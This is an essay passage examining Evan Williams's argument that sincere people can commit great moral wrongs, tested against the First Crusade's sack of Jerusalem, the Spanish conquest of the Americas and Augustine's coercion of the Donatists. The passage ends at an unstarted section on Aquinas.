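# Can Sincere People Commit Great Wrongs? The Argument from Historical Cases

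## What is the claim, and how does the argument from history run?

In moral philosophy, the argument from historical cases concerns how far good intentions protect people from doing terrible things. People who conquered, persecuted and killed on a large scale often said they were doing right and appealed to values their society accepted. If at least some of them were sincere, a person can take part in a great wrong with a clear conscience. Evan Williams's *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) gives a short version of the argument as a step toward a larger claim about the present day.

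The capture of Jerusalem in July 1099, at the end of the First Crusade, is one such case. Raymond d'Aguilers, a priest who marched with the army, left an account that appears with several others in the Medieval Sourcebook's *The Siege and Capture of Jerusalem*. Shortly before the final assault, the crusaders settled their quarrels, gave alms and walked barefoot around the walls behind their clergy, asking God for mercy. When they broke in, they killed men and women in the streets and in the building they called the Temple of Solomon. Raymond described the blood there and called the slaughter a "just and splendid judgment of God". The army then went to the Holy Sepulchre, the church on the traditional site of Christ's tomb, and wept for joy. Raymond did not apologise for any of this, and he expected Christians to celebrate the date in all future ages.

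### The distinctions the argument needs

Whether Raymond and the soldiers around him were sincere depends on what "sincere" means. Here, a sincere person believes that what he does is right and acts partly for that reason. An insincere person claims to be doing right while knowing the act is wrong or not caring whether it is. Few people act from a single motive, so acting partly from a belief that the act is right is enough for sincerity. Fulcher of Chartres, another chronicler of the crusade, reported that squires and foot soldiers at Jerusalem burned a heap of corpses to recover gold coins the dead had swallowed, and that whoever first entered a house kept what he found in it. A few lines later he describes the whole army singing on its way to the holy places. The same men could be both greedy and devout. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1940), in *Conscience and Conscientious Action*,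 warned that people often think they feel a purely moral emotion when their feeling is really mixed. Sincerity therefore comes in degrees, and a man can overstate his own without lying.

A sincere wrongdoer is mistaken about a matter of fact or a matter of value. Elizabeth Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, illustrates factual error with a woman who spoons cyanide into a man's coffee, believing it is sugar. Her values may be perfectly ordinary. A value error is a mistaken view of what matters, who matters, or how much. Gideon Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, imagines a Sumerian lord who buys and sells prisoners of war and people who could not pay their debts. The lord knows that it is bad to be a slave. Harman, discussing an ancient slaveholder of this type, adds that he need not have thought slaves inferior, since anyone might end up on the losing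 side of a battle. He could know all the relevant facts and still think slavery permissible. In Rosen's words, the lord is ignorant "not of fact, but of principle". One way to tell the two errors apart is to ask whether correcting all of a person's factual beliefs would change what he does, as it would for the woman but not for the lord.

Whether an act was wrong is also a separate question from whether the person who did it deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John harmed her for no good reason, so he acted wrongly, but his ignorance may be an excuse, meaning a consideration that lessens or removes blame without making the act right. Most philosophers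 think his ignorance would not excuse him if it were his own fault, for example because he had ignored a warning sign above the button. The argument from history is about whether acts were wrong, so its conclusion could be true even if every sincere wrongdoer had an excuse, as Rosen is inclined to think the Sumerian lord did.

Writers on this subject sometimes infer what a person believed from what his society accepted. In a 1993 interview, *Holy Violence Then and Now* (Miller and Galli), the crusades historian Jonathan Riley-Smith pointed out that the medieval laws of war allowed an army to sack a city that had resisted, as Jerusalem had. The killers could therefore expect approval, but this doesn't show what any one of them believed. A man may go along with an accepted practice because he is afraid, because he profits from it, or because he has never thought about it. He may also believe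 in a cause that most of his neighbours reject.

Social acceptance does make sincere error easier. Rosen describes an ordinary American father of 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not for his daughters', and who would give their being girls as his reason. Everyone he takes seriously thinks the same, and he has never had occasion to doubt it. But even a society that accepts a practice may have members who object to parts of it. At Jerusalem, the nobleman Tancred had taken a group of people on the Temple roof under his protection, and he was furious when other crusaders beheaded many of them the next morning.

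### Williams's version of the argument

Williams, who taught philosophy at the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh when he wrote the paper, uses the term "moral catastrophe" for the worst wrongs that societies commit. He distinguishes a moral catastrophe, which befalls the perpetrators because they become guilty of something dreadful, from the material catastrophe that the victims suffer. A moral catastrophe must meet three conditions. First, the wrongdoing must be serious. If it consists in harming people, the harm must be closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. Second, the wrongdoing must be large in scale, so a single wrongful execution, however tragic, does not qualify. Third, many members of the society must share responsibility for it. In Williams's view, people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced shared responsibility for American slavery, and Germans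 who backed the Nazis for economic or patriotic reasons shared responsibility for the Holocaust.

This definition doesn't mention sincerity, and a society could commit a moral catastrophe knowing that it was wrong. The condition of shared responsibility also gives a reason to expect the participants' beliefs and motives to vary. When an event involves organisers, officials, soldiers and customers, it would be surprising if all of them were sincere or all of them were frauds.

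Williams writes his argument as continuous prose. It comes down to four steps:

1. Many people who did grave wrongs described their conduct in terms of justice, honour or God.
2. It is hard to believe that all of this was pretence.
3. So some of these people believed in what they were doing, and went wrong through moral blind spots and not through ill intent.
4. So human beings can have horrific moral blind spots.

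To support the first step, Williams lists crusaders, inquisitors and conquistadors who killed and tortured in the name of a God they called good. He adds the soldiers and colonisers of later empires, many of them proud to be spreading civilisation, as well as slave-owners proud of their status and men who stone their wives or daughters to death and say honour requires it. The step includes the moral judgement that these were grave wrongs. Williams holds that no adequate moral theory would condone them, and few readers will disagree.

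The argument depends mostly on its second step. Williams allows that some wrongdoers saw the contradictions in the values they professed and carried on out of cynical self-interest. He needs only that some did not. Suppose that a thousand perpetrators professed noble aims, and that each was 99 per cent likely to have been lying. If the cases are independent of one another, the probability that every one of them lied is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. But the cases may not be independent. There may be some general reason why nobody can believe that mass killing is right; perhaps everyone knows better at heart. If so, the number of cases adds nothing. To resist the second step, a critic therefore needs a theory about human beings in general, not just a long list of hypocrites.

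The second step is not enough to establish the third. Someone who is not pretending to others may still have deceived himself, and someone who is honest with himself may have had decent values but bad information. It isn't obvious that either has a "moral blind spot". If the third step is true, the fourth follows, because anything that has happened is possible.

Before turning to history, Williams uses an imagined case to ask whether anyone can do great wrong unknowingly. He supposes that some Nazis sincerely believed that they were doing the right thing and that their actions would improve the human condition in the long run. They believed this because their experience of life had skewed their outlook, not out of cynicism or wilful ignorance. Williams grants that such sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved, but denies that it could alter the fact that their lives were, morally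 speaking, "spectacularly unsuccessful". He calls the supposition plausible and, for real examples, refers readers to a 1974 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, which discusses the SS leader Heinrich Himmler. The imagined case supports the conditional claim that such people, if they existed, still did wrong, but only historical evidence can show that they existed.

Even the conditional assumes moral realism, the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever an individual or a society believes about them. Williams is a moral realist addressing other moral realists. For a relativist, there is no morality beyond the views of individuals and societies, so a Nazi who lived up to his own code and his society's has done nothing wrong, and the argument cannot begin.

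Williams also says it makes little difference whether the error was moral or factual. He compares two antisemites who both advocate genocide. One believes that it is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and the other believes that all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation. Williams thinks neither is much guiltier than the other, because they share the same catastrophic project. He may be right about guilt, and either man would show that sincere people can do terrible things. But Williams's conclusion is about *moral* blind spots, and the conspiracy believer's error seems to be factual, since better information might have stopped him, though it might not have changed the other man's mind at all.

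### What one clean case would look like

The existence claim is that at least some people have committed great wrongs sincerely, and therefore that it is possible to do so. One good example is enough to prove it, however many other wrongdoers were hypocrites.

A historical example must meet four conditions to establish the existence claim. First, the act must be gravely wrong on any view worth taking seriously. Second, the person must have believed at the time that it was right, and there must be better evidence of this than a speech in his own defence, such as what he wrote in private or what he gave up for the cause. Third, the belief must have helped to move him, rather than merely justifying something he would have done anyway. Fourth, he must not have kept the belief through self-deception or affected ignorance, which means choosing not to know what he could and should have known because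 knowing would be inconvenient. To show also that a value error can lead to catastrophe, the example must be one where correcting the person's factual beliefs would not have been enough to stop him.

Rosen's Sumerian lord is close to a model of such a case. Nobody around him objects to slavery on principle. He may be as careful and reflective as anyone could reasonably ask, and it would take "a moral genius" to see that a practice everyone accepts is wrong. But Rosen invented him to fit that description. Real slaveholders profited from slavery, and Harman, following the philosopher Michelle Moody-Adams, observes that a whole privileged group may fail to see that its practices are wrong because its members do not want to see it. Since profit makes the slaveholders' sincerity doubtful, people who lost by what they did are better examples.

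Historians' work on the cost of crusading therefore bears on the question. Riley-Smith said in the interview that a German knight whose lord called him to fight in Italy in the mid-twelfth century expected to spend twice his annual income, and that a French or English knight bound for the Holy Land might spend double that. Knights could raise such a sum only by selling property. Riley-Smith knew of no crusader who came home rich. Fulcher's remark that many poor men grew rich in the sack of Jerusalem fits badly with this, unless they spent the money before they returned. Riley-Smith concluded that crusaders were trying to express love of God and neighbour.

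The historian Conor Kostick describes the evidence behind this view in a 2008 book quoted by TemplarsNow (2019). Many crusaders transferred property to churches and monasteries for cash, and these institutions kept the charters. By the mid-1990s, researchers had used them to identify 549 men and women who definitely took the cross between 1095 and 1131, and 110 who probably did. The charters confirm the high cost of crusading. They also show that few second sons went, which counts against the idea that crusading mainly attracted men with no prospects at home. Concern for the soul and love of Christ appear in them consistently. Kostick values the resulting database but finds it problematic as the key evidence against the charge of greed.

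There is reason to be cautious about deeds of gift to monasteries. Their pious phrases may not reflect the donors' private beliefs, and the deeds are mainly evidence about people who had property to give. In *Interview with Conor Kostick* (2009), Kostick drew attention to warriors called *iuvenes* in the sources, who had not yet become heads of household and presumably had more to gain from conquest.

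The expense is evidence against simple greed, but weaker evidence against self-interest of another sort, because crusaders expected a spiritual reward. Riley-Smith came to regard penance as the most important feature of the movement. In a passage that *Jonathan Riley-Smith on the Motivations of the First Crusaders* (2016) quotes, he wrote that the idea of penitential war gave fighting the same merit as prayer and fasting. Yet a man who spends four years' income for the good of his soul must think that God approves of the enterprise, so even this motive presupposes a sincere belief. The harder problem is that the money went on the expedition as a whole, so it is good evidence that many crusaders believed in the war but much poorer evidence of what a soldier thought as he killed people on the Temple roof. Riley-Smith also mentioned the strain of long campaigns, under which discipline can collapse.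 Raymond's verdict is more direct testimony about the massacre, though he gave it after the event and for Christian readers.

### Why the cases need examining

Williams's larger aim is to establish the inductive claim that most societies have unknowingly done great wrongs, so ours probably does too. This claim is much stronger than the existence claim, and establishing it requires both a tally across many societies and a reason to think that the present resembles the past.

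People who find the inductive claim attractive tend to treat the history as settled. In *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), an essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher lays out the induction in numbered premises. He thinks the writings and testimony of people in past societies firmly support the premise about those societies, but a hypocrite would have left much the same testimony. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a later blog post that restates Williams's paper of the same title, asserts that slave-owners in the American South and conquering Vikings saw no moral problem with their behaviour, but offers no evidence about either group.

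Williams is more guarded, writing that he is not a historian and that his view of past wrongdoers is largely an impression. That impression may well be correct, but his second step is a claim about what particular people believed, and nobody can confirm it without studying those people.

Each case has three possible explanations. The wrongdoers may have been insincere, knowing or suspecting that they were doing wrong and using moral language to hide it. They may have made a factual error, holding tolerable values but false beliefs about the world, such as belief in a nonexistent conspiracy. Or they may have made a value error, in which case they were mistaken about what matters, who matters or how much, and would have carried on even if they had known the facts. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same event. At Jerusalem, the squires who sifted ashes for gold may not have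 shared the beliefs of the priest who saw God's judgment there.

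## Did the Spanish conquerors of the Americas believe they were in the right?

Crusaders paid heavily for their war, which is some evidence that they believed in it. The Spaniards who conquered the Caribbean, Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century hoped to get rich, and many did, so their sincerity is harder to establish. But they left a better record of their doubts. Spaniards argued about the justice of the conquest while it was going on, in sermons, before the king's advisers and in the confessional.

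Much of the argument was about the encomienda, a grant by which the crown gave a Spaniard, the encomendero, a right to the labour and tribute of a group of native people. In return, he was supposed to protect them and have them taught the Catholic faith. In practice, as Carman notes in a study of the period's debates on just war, the encomienda often deprived native people of basic freedoms and of control over their land.

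On 21 December 1511 the friar Antonio de Montesinos preached against the settlers' treatment of the native people of Hispaniola. He asked the settlers "by what right and by what justice" they held the islanders in such servitude, and why they killed them to get gold every day. *Responding to the Requerimiento*, an essay on how sixteenth-century writers imagined the first meetings between Spaniards and Mexicans, explains why the sermon alarmed the court. Papal decrees of 1493 had given Castile sovereignty over the Americas and a duty to convert the inhabitants. But lawyers and theologians had found nothing in natural law, the moral law they thought human reason could discover unaided, to justify taking people's land and enslaving them. If the settlers had no right to native labour, the crown's own right was in doubt. King Ferdinand called a meeting at Burgos in 1512 and asked two jurists for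 their opinions.

### The Requerimiento

This led to the Requerimiento, or "requirement", of 1513, a statement that Spaniards had to read to native people before making war on them. Its author was probably Juan López de Palacios Rubios, one of the two jurists. Israeli (2022), in *The Requerimiento in the Old World*, describes the legal problem he faced. Under Roman law a conqueror could enslave people and take their land only in a just war, which meant a defensive one, and the islanders had not attacked Spain. Palacios Rubios accepted that they were the rightful masters of their lands, but only until they learned of the arrival of Christianity. From then on they owed obedience to the Church, and if they resisted, Christians could justly make war on them. The Spaniards therefore had to inform them of Christianity's arrival before attacking.

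The English text in Teaching Legal History's *El Requerimiento* begins with the creation of the world. The Spaniard reading it spoke for Ferdinand and his daughter Juana. He told his listeners that they and the Spaniards descended from the same man and woman, that God had put St Peter in charge of the whole human race, and that one of Peter's successors as pope had given these lands to the Spanish monarchs. They could see the documents. He asked them to take the time they needed to consider this, and then to accept the Church, the pope and the monarchs as their superiors and let priests preach to them. If they agreed, they would keep their families, lands and freedom, and nobody would force them to become Christians.

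If they refused, or "maliciously" delayed, the Spaniards would make war on them in every way possible, enslave them with their wives and children, and take their goods. The reader declared that any resulting deaths "are your fault, and not that of their Highnesses, or ours". He then asked a notary to certify that he had said this.

Accounts describe Spaniards reading the Requerimiento where its intended listeners could not hear or understand it. Devereux (2018), in *Introduction*, retells a story from Bartolomé de las Casas, the Dominican friar who became the best-known critic of the conquest. A party of conquistadors crossing the Isthmus of Panama by night stopped half a league from a village and read the text. Before daybreak they attacked and burned the straw houses with women and children asleep inside. According to PBS's *All the World is Human*, Spaniards once read it in their own camp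 to the beat of a drum, and ship captains had it read from the deck as they approached an island, then sent out slaving parties at night. Spaniards also read it to trees, empty beaches and abandoned villages, according to Milestone Documents' *Requerimiento*. They read it in Spanish, which the intended listeners did not know. Las Casas wrote that he could not decide whether to laugh or cry. Palacios Rubios, who wrote the text, supposedly laughed aloud when he heard how captains were using it.

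The Requerimiento suggests that Ferdinand had some scruples, although Northeastern University's *What Did El Requerimiento Say?* treats it as less a legal document than a ceremonial object that justified brutality. He could have threatened the islanders without any theology. His lawyers could also have ignored the distinction between people who had rejected Christianity and those who had never had the chance to accept or reject it, for whom the warning was meant. Israeli, following Devereux, points out that Christians in the medieval Mediterranean saw no legal duty to warn Muslims before attacking them, because Muslims had already rejected Christianity.

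Israeli's main finding also makes the procedure look less bizarre. Castilians of all ranks had long used a requerimiento in ordinary disputes. The claimant or his agent made the demand to his opponent in person, before a notary and at least two witnesses, and the notary recorded both the demand and the reply. In 1468 an agent of the future Queen Isabella used one to claim the castle of Zafra from its warden. Such demands often helped the parties avoid violence. For a Spaniard of 1513, then, reading out a demand before a notary was a familiar way of acting lawfully.

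But anyone who knew the custom also knew that the other party had to be there and could answer. The captain who read the Requerimiento to a sleeping village from half a league away cannot have believed that he had informed anyone. At most, he believed that completing the formality put him in the right. He also had a reason to want the reading certified, since captives taken in a just war could legally be sold. Raiders along the American coasts regularly called their expeditions just wars for this reason, and the slave trade prospered well into the 1530s. Some of those who commissioned the Requerimiento seem to have acted out of scruple, but many of those who used it seem to have treated it as a legal fiction. Even the scruple was partly about the crown's title to its new possessions, not only about the people who lived there.

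### The debate at Valladolid

Ferdinand's grandson Charles V went further. His New Laws of 1542 forbade the enslavement of native people and would have gradually ended the encomienda by stopping new grants and letting existing ones lapse when their holders died. In Peru the encomenderos revolted under Gonzalo Pizarro and expelled the viceroy, and in 1545 Charles withdrew the rule against inheritance. In 1550 he ordered a panel of lawyers and theologians to meet at Valladolid and consider whether he could lawfully subdue the Indians by war before anyone had preached to them, so that they would be easier to teach afterward.

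Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar who had never crossed the Atlantic, argued that the king of Spain could lawfully make war on the Indians before preaching to them. Bartolomé de Las Casas disagreed. They spoke separately at the first session, in August and September 1550. Sepúlveda spoke first and later read a summary of Las Casas's very long speech. He wrote answers to twelve of Las Casas's objections, and Las Casas replied to each answer before the panel met again in April 1551. Las Casas published the papers in 1552, and Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023) translate them in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*. Their notes show that Las Casas sharpened the insults for the printed edition, so his replies are a detailed but hostile guide to what Sepúlveda thought.

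Sepúlveda's first of four main arguments for the war was that the Indians were naturally inferior. Aristotle had written of barbarians who lacked the reason to govern themselves, and Sepúlveda put the Indians in this class. Las Casas answered in *In Defense of the Indians* that Aristotle also described barbarians with lawful governments of their own, and that people with cities, judges, commerce and kings plainly belonged with these. He reminded Sepúlveda that a Roman historian had called the Spaniards barbarous and wild, and asked whether the Romans would have been right to share out Sepúlveda's ancestors and work them in the mines. Even if the Indians had been dull, he added, it would not follow that cleverer people had the right to subdue them by force.

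Sepúlveda's second ground was that the Indians had broken natural law, above all by worshipping idols. God had ordered the Israelites to destroy the idolatrous peoples of Canaan, and Sepúlveda took this to show that Christians could at least subjugate idolaters by war. Las Casas replied that the order applied only to those peoples, and that the Israelites never fought a nation outside the Promised Land for idolatry alone. He also argued that the Church had no power to punish people who had never belonged to it, since St Paul had asked what business it was of his to judge outsiders. A ruler could ban idolatry among his own subjects, as the Christian emperors of Rome had done, but the Indians were not his subjects. When Sepúlveda protested that he wanted to subdue the Indians, not kill them, Las Casas asked exactly how many he would have killed, and where he would draw the line.

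The third ground is the most likely to trouble a modern reader. Sepúlveda said the Mexicans had sacrificed more than 20,000 people a year, and that Spain had therefore saved 600,000 lives in the thirty years since the conquest. Las Casas said the number had not been even fifty a year, because otherwise the Spaniards would not have found the country so full of people. He called the higher figure an invention of "tyrants" looking for an excuse. He wrote that the Spaniards had sacrificed more people each year to their beloved goddess, Greed, than the Indians had sacrificed to their gods in a century. He put the deaths under Spanish rule at twenty million.

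Neither man's figure for human sacrifice is reliable. Carman reports that scholars now tend to agree that sacrifice took place on a large scale but avoid giving even rough estimates. Las Casas's case did not depend on his figure, though. He argued that a just war excuses killing innocent people only if there is no other way to win it, and that only necessity can justify going to war. He saw no necessity here because he predicted, optimistically, that preaching could end the sacrifices.

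Fourth, Sepúlveda held that war would open the way to preaching. He took a comparison from St Augustine: a delirious patient hates the doctor who cures him and a naughty boy hates the master who beats him, but both benefit in the end. Las Casas pointed out that Augustine had been writing about heretics, who, unlike the Indians, had committed themselves to the Church in baptism. He added that soldiers who robbed and raped would teach the Indians to hate the faith, and offered the province of Verapaz in Guatemala as proof that friars could convert people without an army. Sepúlveda countered that Luis de Cáncer, the first friar to enter Verapaz, had been killed in Florida in 1549. Las Casas answered that four Spanish fleets had already ravaged that coast, and that the people there had no way of telling a missionary from a soldier.

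The panel declared no winner, though Carman mentions one historian who argues that Las Casas prevailed.

### Human sacrifice as an honest mistake

In his eleventh reply, Las Casas also argued that the people who performed human sacrifice had made an understandable mistake. He was describing a second case of sincere wrongdoing, this one on the Indigenous side of the war.

He began from a belief he shared with them, that human beings owe God everything. If they do, the most precious thing they can offer is a human life, and it is hard to prove by reason alone that they should not offer it. He claimed that nearly every people in history had practised human sacrifice, including the Gauls, the Romans and the ancient Spaniards. He argued that when God told Abraham to sacrifice Isaac, the sacrifice was owed, and God stopped it out of mercy. Jephthah, a leader of the Israelites, sacrificed his daughter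 to keep a vow, and the New Testament lists him among the faithful. Some of this history is weak. Carman cites research showing that human sacrifice was not a regular part of Greek or Roman religion in historical times.

Las Casas then explained why an individual Mexican could not reasonably have known better. In any nation, he wrote, an opinion counts as "probable" if the people considered wisest there hold it and act on it, even if they are wrong. Ordinary people are not obliged to ask foreign scholars whether their own priests are right.

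He also took from Thomas Aquinas the idea that "a misguided belief binds and obliges just as much as a correct one", though not in the same way. His example was a man who is convinced that God commands him to sleep with another man's wife. The man sins if he refuses, because he believes he is disobeying God, but he also sins if he goes ahead, because adultery is wrong. The idolater was in the same position. Because he believed his gods were the true God, he had a duty to defend them, with his life if necessary, yet worshipping them broke God's law.

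Las Casas offered the Indians only a limited excuse for human sacrifice. He said that no human court could justly punish it, and that the Indians could not be expected to believe the first Christians who told them it was a sin, least of all if those Christians arrived with an army. He did not say that sacrifice was harmless, and he declined to guess how God would judge it. Carman also finds in Las Casas the bolder claim that human sacrifice did not violate natural law at all. The two positions fit together awkwardly, because if the practice broke no natural law, it is less clear what the Indians' mistake was. Domingo de Soto, the theologian who summarised the debate for the panel, seems to have been reluctant to pass on the full argument.

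All this is an advocate's reasoning about what the Mexicans might have believed, and direct testimony is scarce. The best-known candidate is a speech that Aztec priests supposedly gave to the first Franciscan missionaries in 1524, saying that their gods provided food and rain and that they would rather die than give up those gods. *Responding to the Requerimiento* shows that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún composed it forty years later. He wrote it first in Spanish, modeled on a classical oration, so that preachers could practice answering such arguments.

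One sign that Las Casas was right about the Aztecs' sincerity is that his opponent, Sepúlveda, agreed with him. In a passage that Carman quotes, a character who speaks for Sepúlveda says that the Mexicans worshipped the devil as God and "thought no sacrifices were enough to appease him". On this account they were sincere, but wrong about whom they were worshipping and what he wanted. If both men were right, Aztec priests killed innocent people because they believed it was their duty.

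### What the conquerors put in their wills

Sepúlveda and Las Casas were scholars and churchmen, so to learn what the conquerors thought, historians have turned to what the conquerors wrote when they expected to die. In 1552 Las Casas published a manual for priests who heard conquerors' confessions. The penitent had to appear before a notary, declare which conquests he had taken part in, and give his confessor legal power to return his property to the Indians. Las Casas thought the penitent should return all of it. In 1560 the archbishop of Lima and the heads of the religious orders in Peru issued a version adapted to local conditions. A man who refused to make restitution could not expect absolution, and if he died without it, he risked hell.

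In *La restitución de bienes a los indios por los encomenderos*, Maldavsky (2024) examines 76 notarial documents from Peru, mostly wills, concerning 70 people. Of the 23 wills and codicils (additions to wills) made between 1536 and 1549, only four mention the souls or the conversion of Indians, and none provides for restitution. The will of Diego Gavilán, from 1536, is typical. He had received 3,884 pesos of gold and 181 marks of silver at Cajamarca, where the Spaniards captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa. He asked God's pardon for all his sins but did not mention the conquest. He thanked God for letting him acquire property in America, and ordered 950 masses in his Spanish home town and 150 in the Indies.

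The records change completely between 1550 and 1571, when 26 documents refer to 22 separate restitutions. Encomenderos gave back money or livestock, excused their Indians from tribute, founded hospitals or paid for clothes. One of them, Francisco de Fuentes, ruined and disinherited his family to do it. The practice fades after 1572. The 27 later documents still record restitutions, but gifts to religious orders and to hospitals for Indians often accompany or replace them. Maldavsky warns that the archives have gaps and that her figures show only a tendency. She also warns against treating the absence of restitution from a will as evidence of a clear conscience, since men who had never heard of restitution could not have included it.

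The timing suggests that the clergy prompted the restitutions, and most historians have seen them as a sign of the friars' influence. But several conquerors used them to insist that they had done nothing wrong in going to war. Nicolás de Ribera had fought for Spain in North Africa before he joined Francisco Pizarro's expeditions to Peru, and he held an encomienda in the valley of Ica. When he founded a hospital for his Indians in 1556, he declared that he had acted throughout in good faith. He had believed it was lawful to make war on the people of Peru so that they would give up their religion and hear the gospel, because they were infidels and because the king had authorised the war under a commission from the pope. He then admitted to "some excesses", for which he offered to make amends. He had mistreated Indians, taken things from them without right, collected too much tribute and given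 them too little religious instruction. In 1563 he confirmed the gift and again pleaded good faith.

Lucas Martínez Vegazo, encomendero of Tarapacá, was more defiant. In his will of 1565 he swore that the war had seemed just to him because it was waged by a Christian governor sent by a Christian king, as a war might be against Turks and Moors. He said that if he had known it was unjust, he would have made his living some other way and never come to Peru. He added that God knew he was telling the truth, and that no theologian or other human being could know his intentions.

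In the instructions of 1560, the clergy allowed for a man who had thought the war just, but they doubted that any such man existed and required restitution from him anyway. Their scepticism seems inconsistent with Las Casas's defence of the Mexicans. If an ordinary person may trust the people his nation considers wise, then a soldier who trusted his pope, his king and his king's lawyers would seem to have the same excuse. Las Casas would have disagreed, because he thought all the conquerors were in mortal sin. He could have said that they had read or at least heard the gospel, that the crown had forbidden them to abuse the Indians, and that friars had been denouncing such wars since 1511. These are real differences between the two cases, but they show how easily a Spaniard could have discovered his mistake, not that he had discovered it.

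Maldavsky thinks the conquerors were still convinced, twenty or thirty years later, that they had been entitled to conquer Peru. She does not think they were simply lying or simply afraid of hell. They had grown up with the idea that war against infidels served God and earned a man honour and reward, and the encomienda was that reward. Admitting that the conquest was unjust would have meant giving up their claim to a place among the nobility, for themselves and their heirs. Martínez Vegazo wished he had earned his living elsewhere, but Maldavsky notes that fighting the Turks might not have made him as rich.

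### Theorists, crown and soldiers

Sepúlveda is perhaps the Spaniard in the dispute whose sincerity is easiest to believe. Las Casas accused him of flattering the king and feigning zeal for the crown, but also wrote that at heart he did not think Sepúlveda could be "truly cognizant of the damage he is doing", which an enemy had no reason to concede. Sepúlveda also kept pressing his case after the universities of Salamanca and Alcalá had condemned his book and the royal councils had refused four or five times to let it be printed. His persistence might have come from vanity rather than conviction, and Las Casas says that men who had profited from the conquest had put him up to writing. Several of the claims he relied on, such as the number of sacrifices, came from such men. Sepúlveda killed no one himself, but he seems to have believed the arguments he gave to people who did.

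It is harder to say what the crown believed, partly because several monarchs ruled over those sixty years. In the instructions for Columbus's second voyage, which Las Casas quotes, the monarchs told him to treat the Indians lovingly and to punish severely anyone who did not. Isabella repeated the wish in her will. The New Laws were a serious attempt to act on it, and they provoked a rebellion against the king. Las Casas inferred that the monarchs had never ordered a war of conquest, and that any order that seemed to permit one rested on lies the conquerors had told them. But he was appealing to the king's council and had good reason to flatter it, and the Requerimiento was a threat of war made in the monarchs' names.

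The Spanish monarchs also depended partly on wealth from the colonies. Teaching American History observes that distance and slow communications made it hard for them to control what Spaniards did in their name, and that their need for this wealth made them less willing to try. They kept asking whether their wars were just but let them continue while they waited for an answer, so they are a better example of rulers who put self-interest ahead of their doubts than of sincere wrongdoers.

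The most damaging testimony about the soldiers comes from Sepúlveda, who defended their wars. He argued that if the king ended conquest, nobody would go to the Indies even for thirty ducats a month, whereas now men spared "neither danger nor expense" because of what they hoped to gain from the mines and from Indian labour. Las Casas replied that he could well believe it. Greed does not rule out sincerity, but it makes it hard to show that belief in the cause also motivated a man. Martínez Vegazo swore that it did, but there is no way to verify his claim.

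The wills are better evidence of belief than most statements that men make in their own defence. The men who made them thought that they would soon face God, who would know if they lied, and they pleaded good faith to confessors who wanted to hear repentance. But they were also protecting their families' standing, and they wrote decades after the killing, when they had had time to persuade themselves. The survivors who became encomenderos were also the ones for whom the conquest had turned out well. Ribera had joined in expelling the viceroy in 1544 before going back to the king's side, so he was not always loyal to the crown when his encomienda was at stake. He probably did believe that the war was just. But he confessed the beatings and the extra tribute as sins, and it is unclear from the documents whether he had known they were wrong at the time.

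## Why did Christian authorities persecute heretics and witches?

Augustine of Hippo, whose letters became the standard Christian defence of religious coercion, at first opposed it. In his day the Christians of Roman North Africa were split between the Catholic Church and the Donatists, who had left it almost a century earlier. The Donatists had rejected a bishop of Carthage because they believed that the men who ordained him had surrendered sacred books during a persecution. In *Letter 93*, written in 408 to a Donatist bishop named Vincentius, Augustine recalled that he had once wanted Catholics to "fight only by arguments", since people whom the law drove into the Church might only pretend to believe. His colleagues changed his mind by showing him the results of coercion in his own town, which had been entirely Donatist until fear of the emperor's laws brought it into the Catholic Church,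 and whose people now detested the sect.

The conquerors of Peru defended themselves by claiming a right to make war. Augustine made the stronger claim that coercion was good for the people he coerced. If he and the churchmen who followed him were sincere, they did harm out of concern for their victims, or at least for their victims' neighbours.

### Augustine's falling house

Augustine compared the Donatists to a delirious patient, as Sepúlveda later did the Indians. But they were a harder case than a patient who recovers and is grateful, because some of their militants, the Circumcellions, threatened to kill themselves if the state suppressed their church. A few had already thrown themselves off cliffs or into fires. Augustine answered this threat in *Letter 185*, written about 417 to a Roman officer named Boniface. He imagined a house about to collapse, with people inside who refuse to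 leave. Rescuers can drag one of them out, but the others will then jump from the windows and die. Augustine thought the rescuers should save the one and console themselves for the loss of the rest. He thought the duty was greater still when the rescue was from hell, and he asked whether love should abandon everyone to eternal fire because it feared "the shortlived fires of the furnace for a few".

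The fires in that sentence are ones that Donatists lit to burn themselves. Augustine was defending fines, and exile for Donatist clergy, and he noted with approval that the law did not impose death. He and some other bishops had asked for a milder law that would fine Donatist clergy only in districts where Catholics had suffered violence, but the emperor banned the sect outright before their envoys reached the court.

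Augustine also had to explain why coercion was wrong when pagans used it against Christians but not when Christians used it. He answered that Pharaoh and Moses both afflicted the Israelites, but Pharaoh did it from lust for power and Moses from love. He judged coercion by its motive and by whether it forced people towards something good or bad. As the Protestant philosopher Pierre Bayle objected in 1686, any church can defend its own coercion this way.

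The evidence on whether Augustine believed his own argument is mixed. He had something to gain, since the emperors had transferred the Donatists' church buildings and endowments to the Catholics, and the Donatists accused him of coveting them. Augustine replied that a greedy man would hardly force people to join him and share the property. This answer was clever but incomplete, because Catholic bishops would control what the newcomers shared. But he openly told an opponent that he had changed his mind, which suggests sincerity, and he had reasons for alarm unrelated to property. At Bagai, Donatists had beaten the Catholic bishop with boards from his own altar, stabbed him in the groin and thrown him from a tower.

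Augustine's evidence that coercion worked was weak. Much of it came from converts who told him how grateful they were, but people who had changed churches under threat of a fine had good reason to say that to a bishop. He conceded that many had only pretended to convert, although he thought most of them came to believe after hearing enough Catholic preaching. He seems to have been sincere, but too ready to believe favourable reports.

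### Aquinas and the arithmetic of souls

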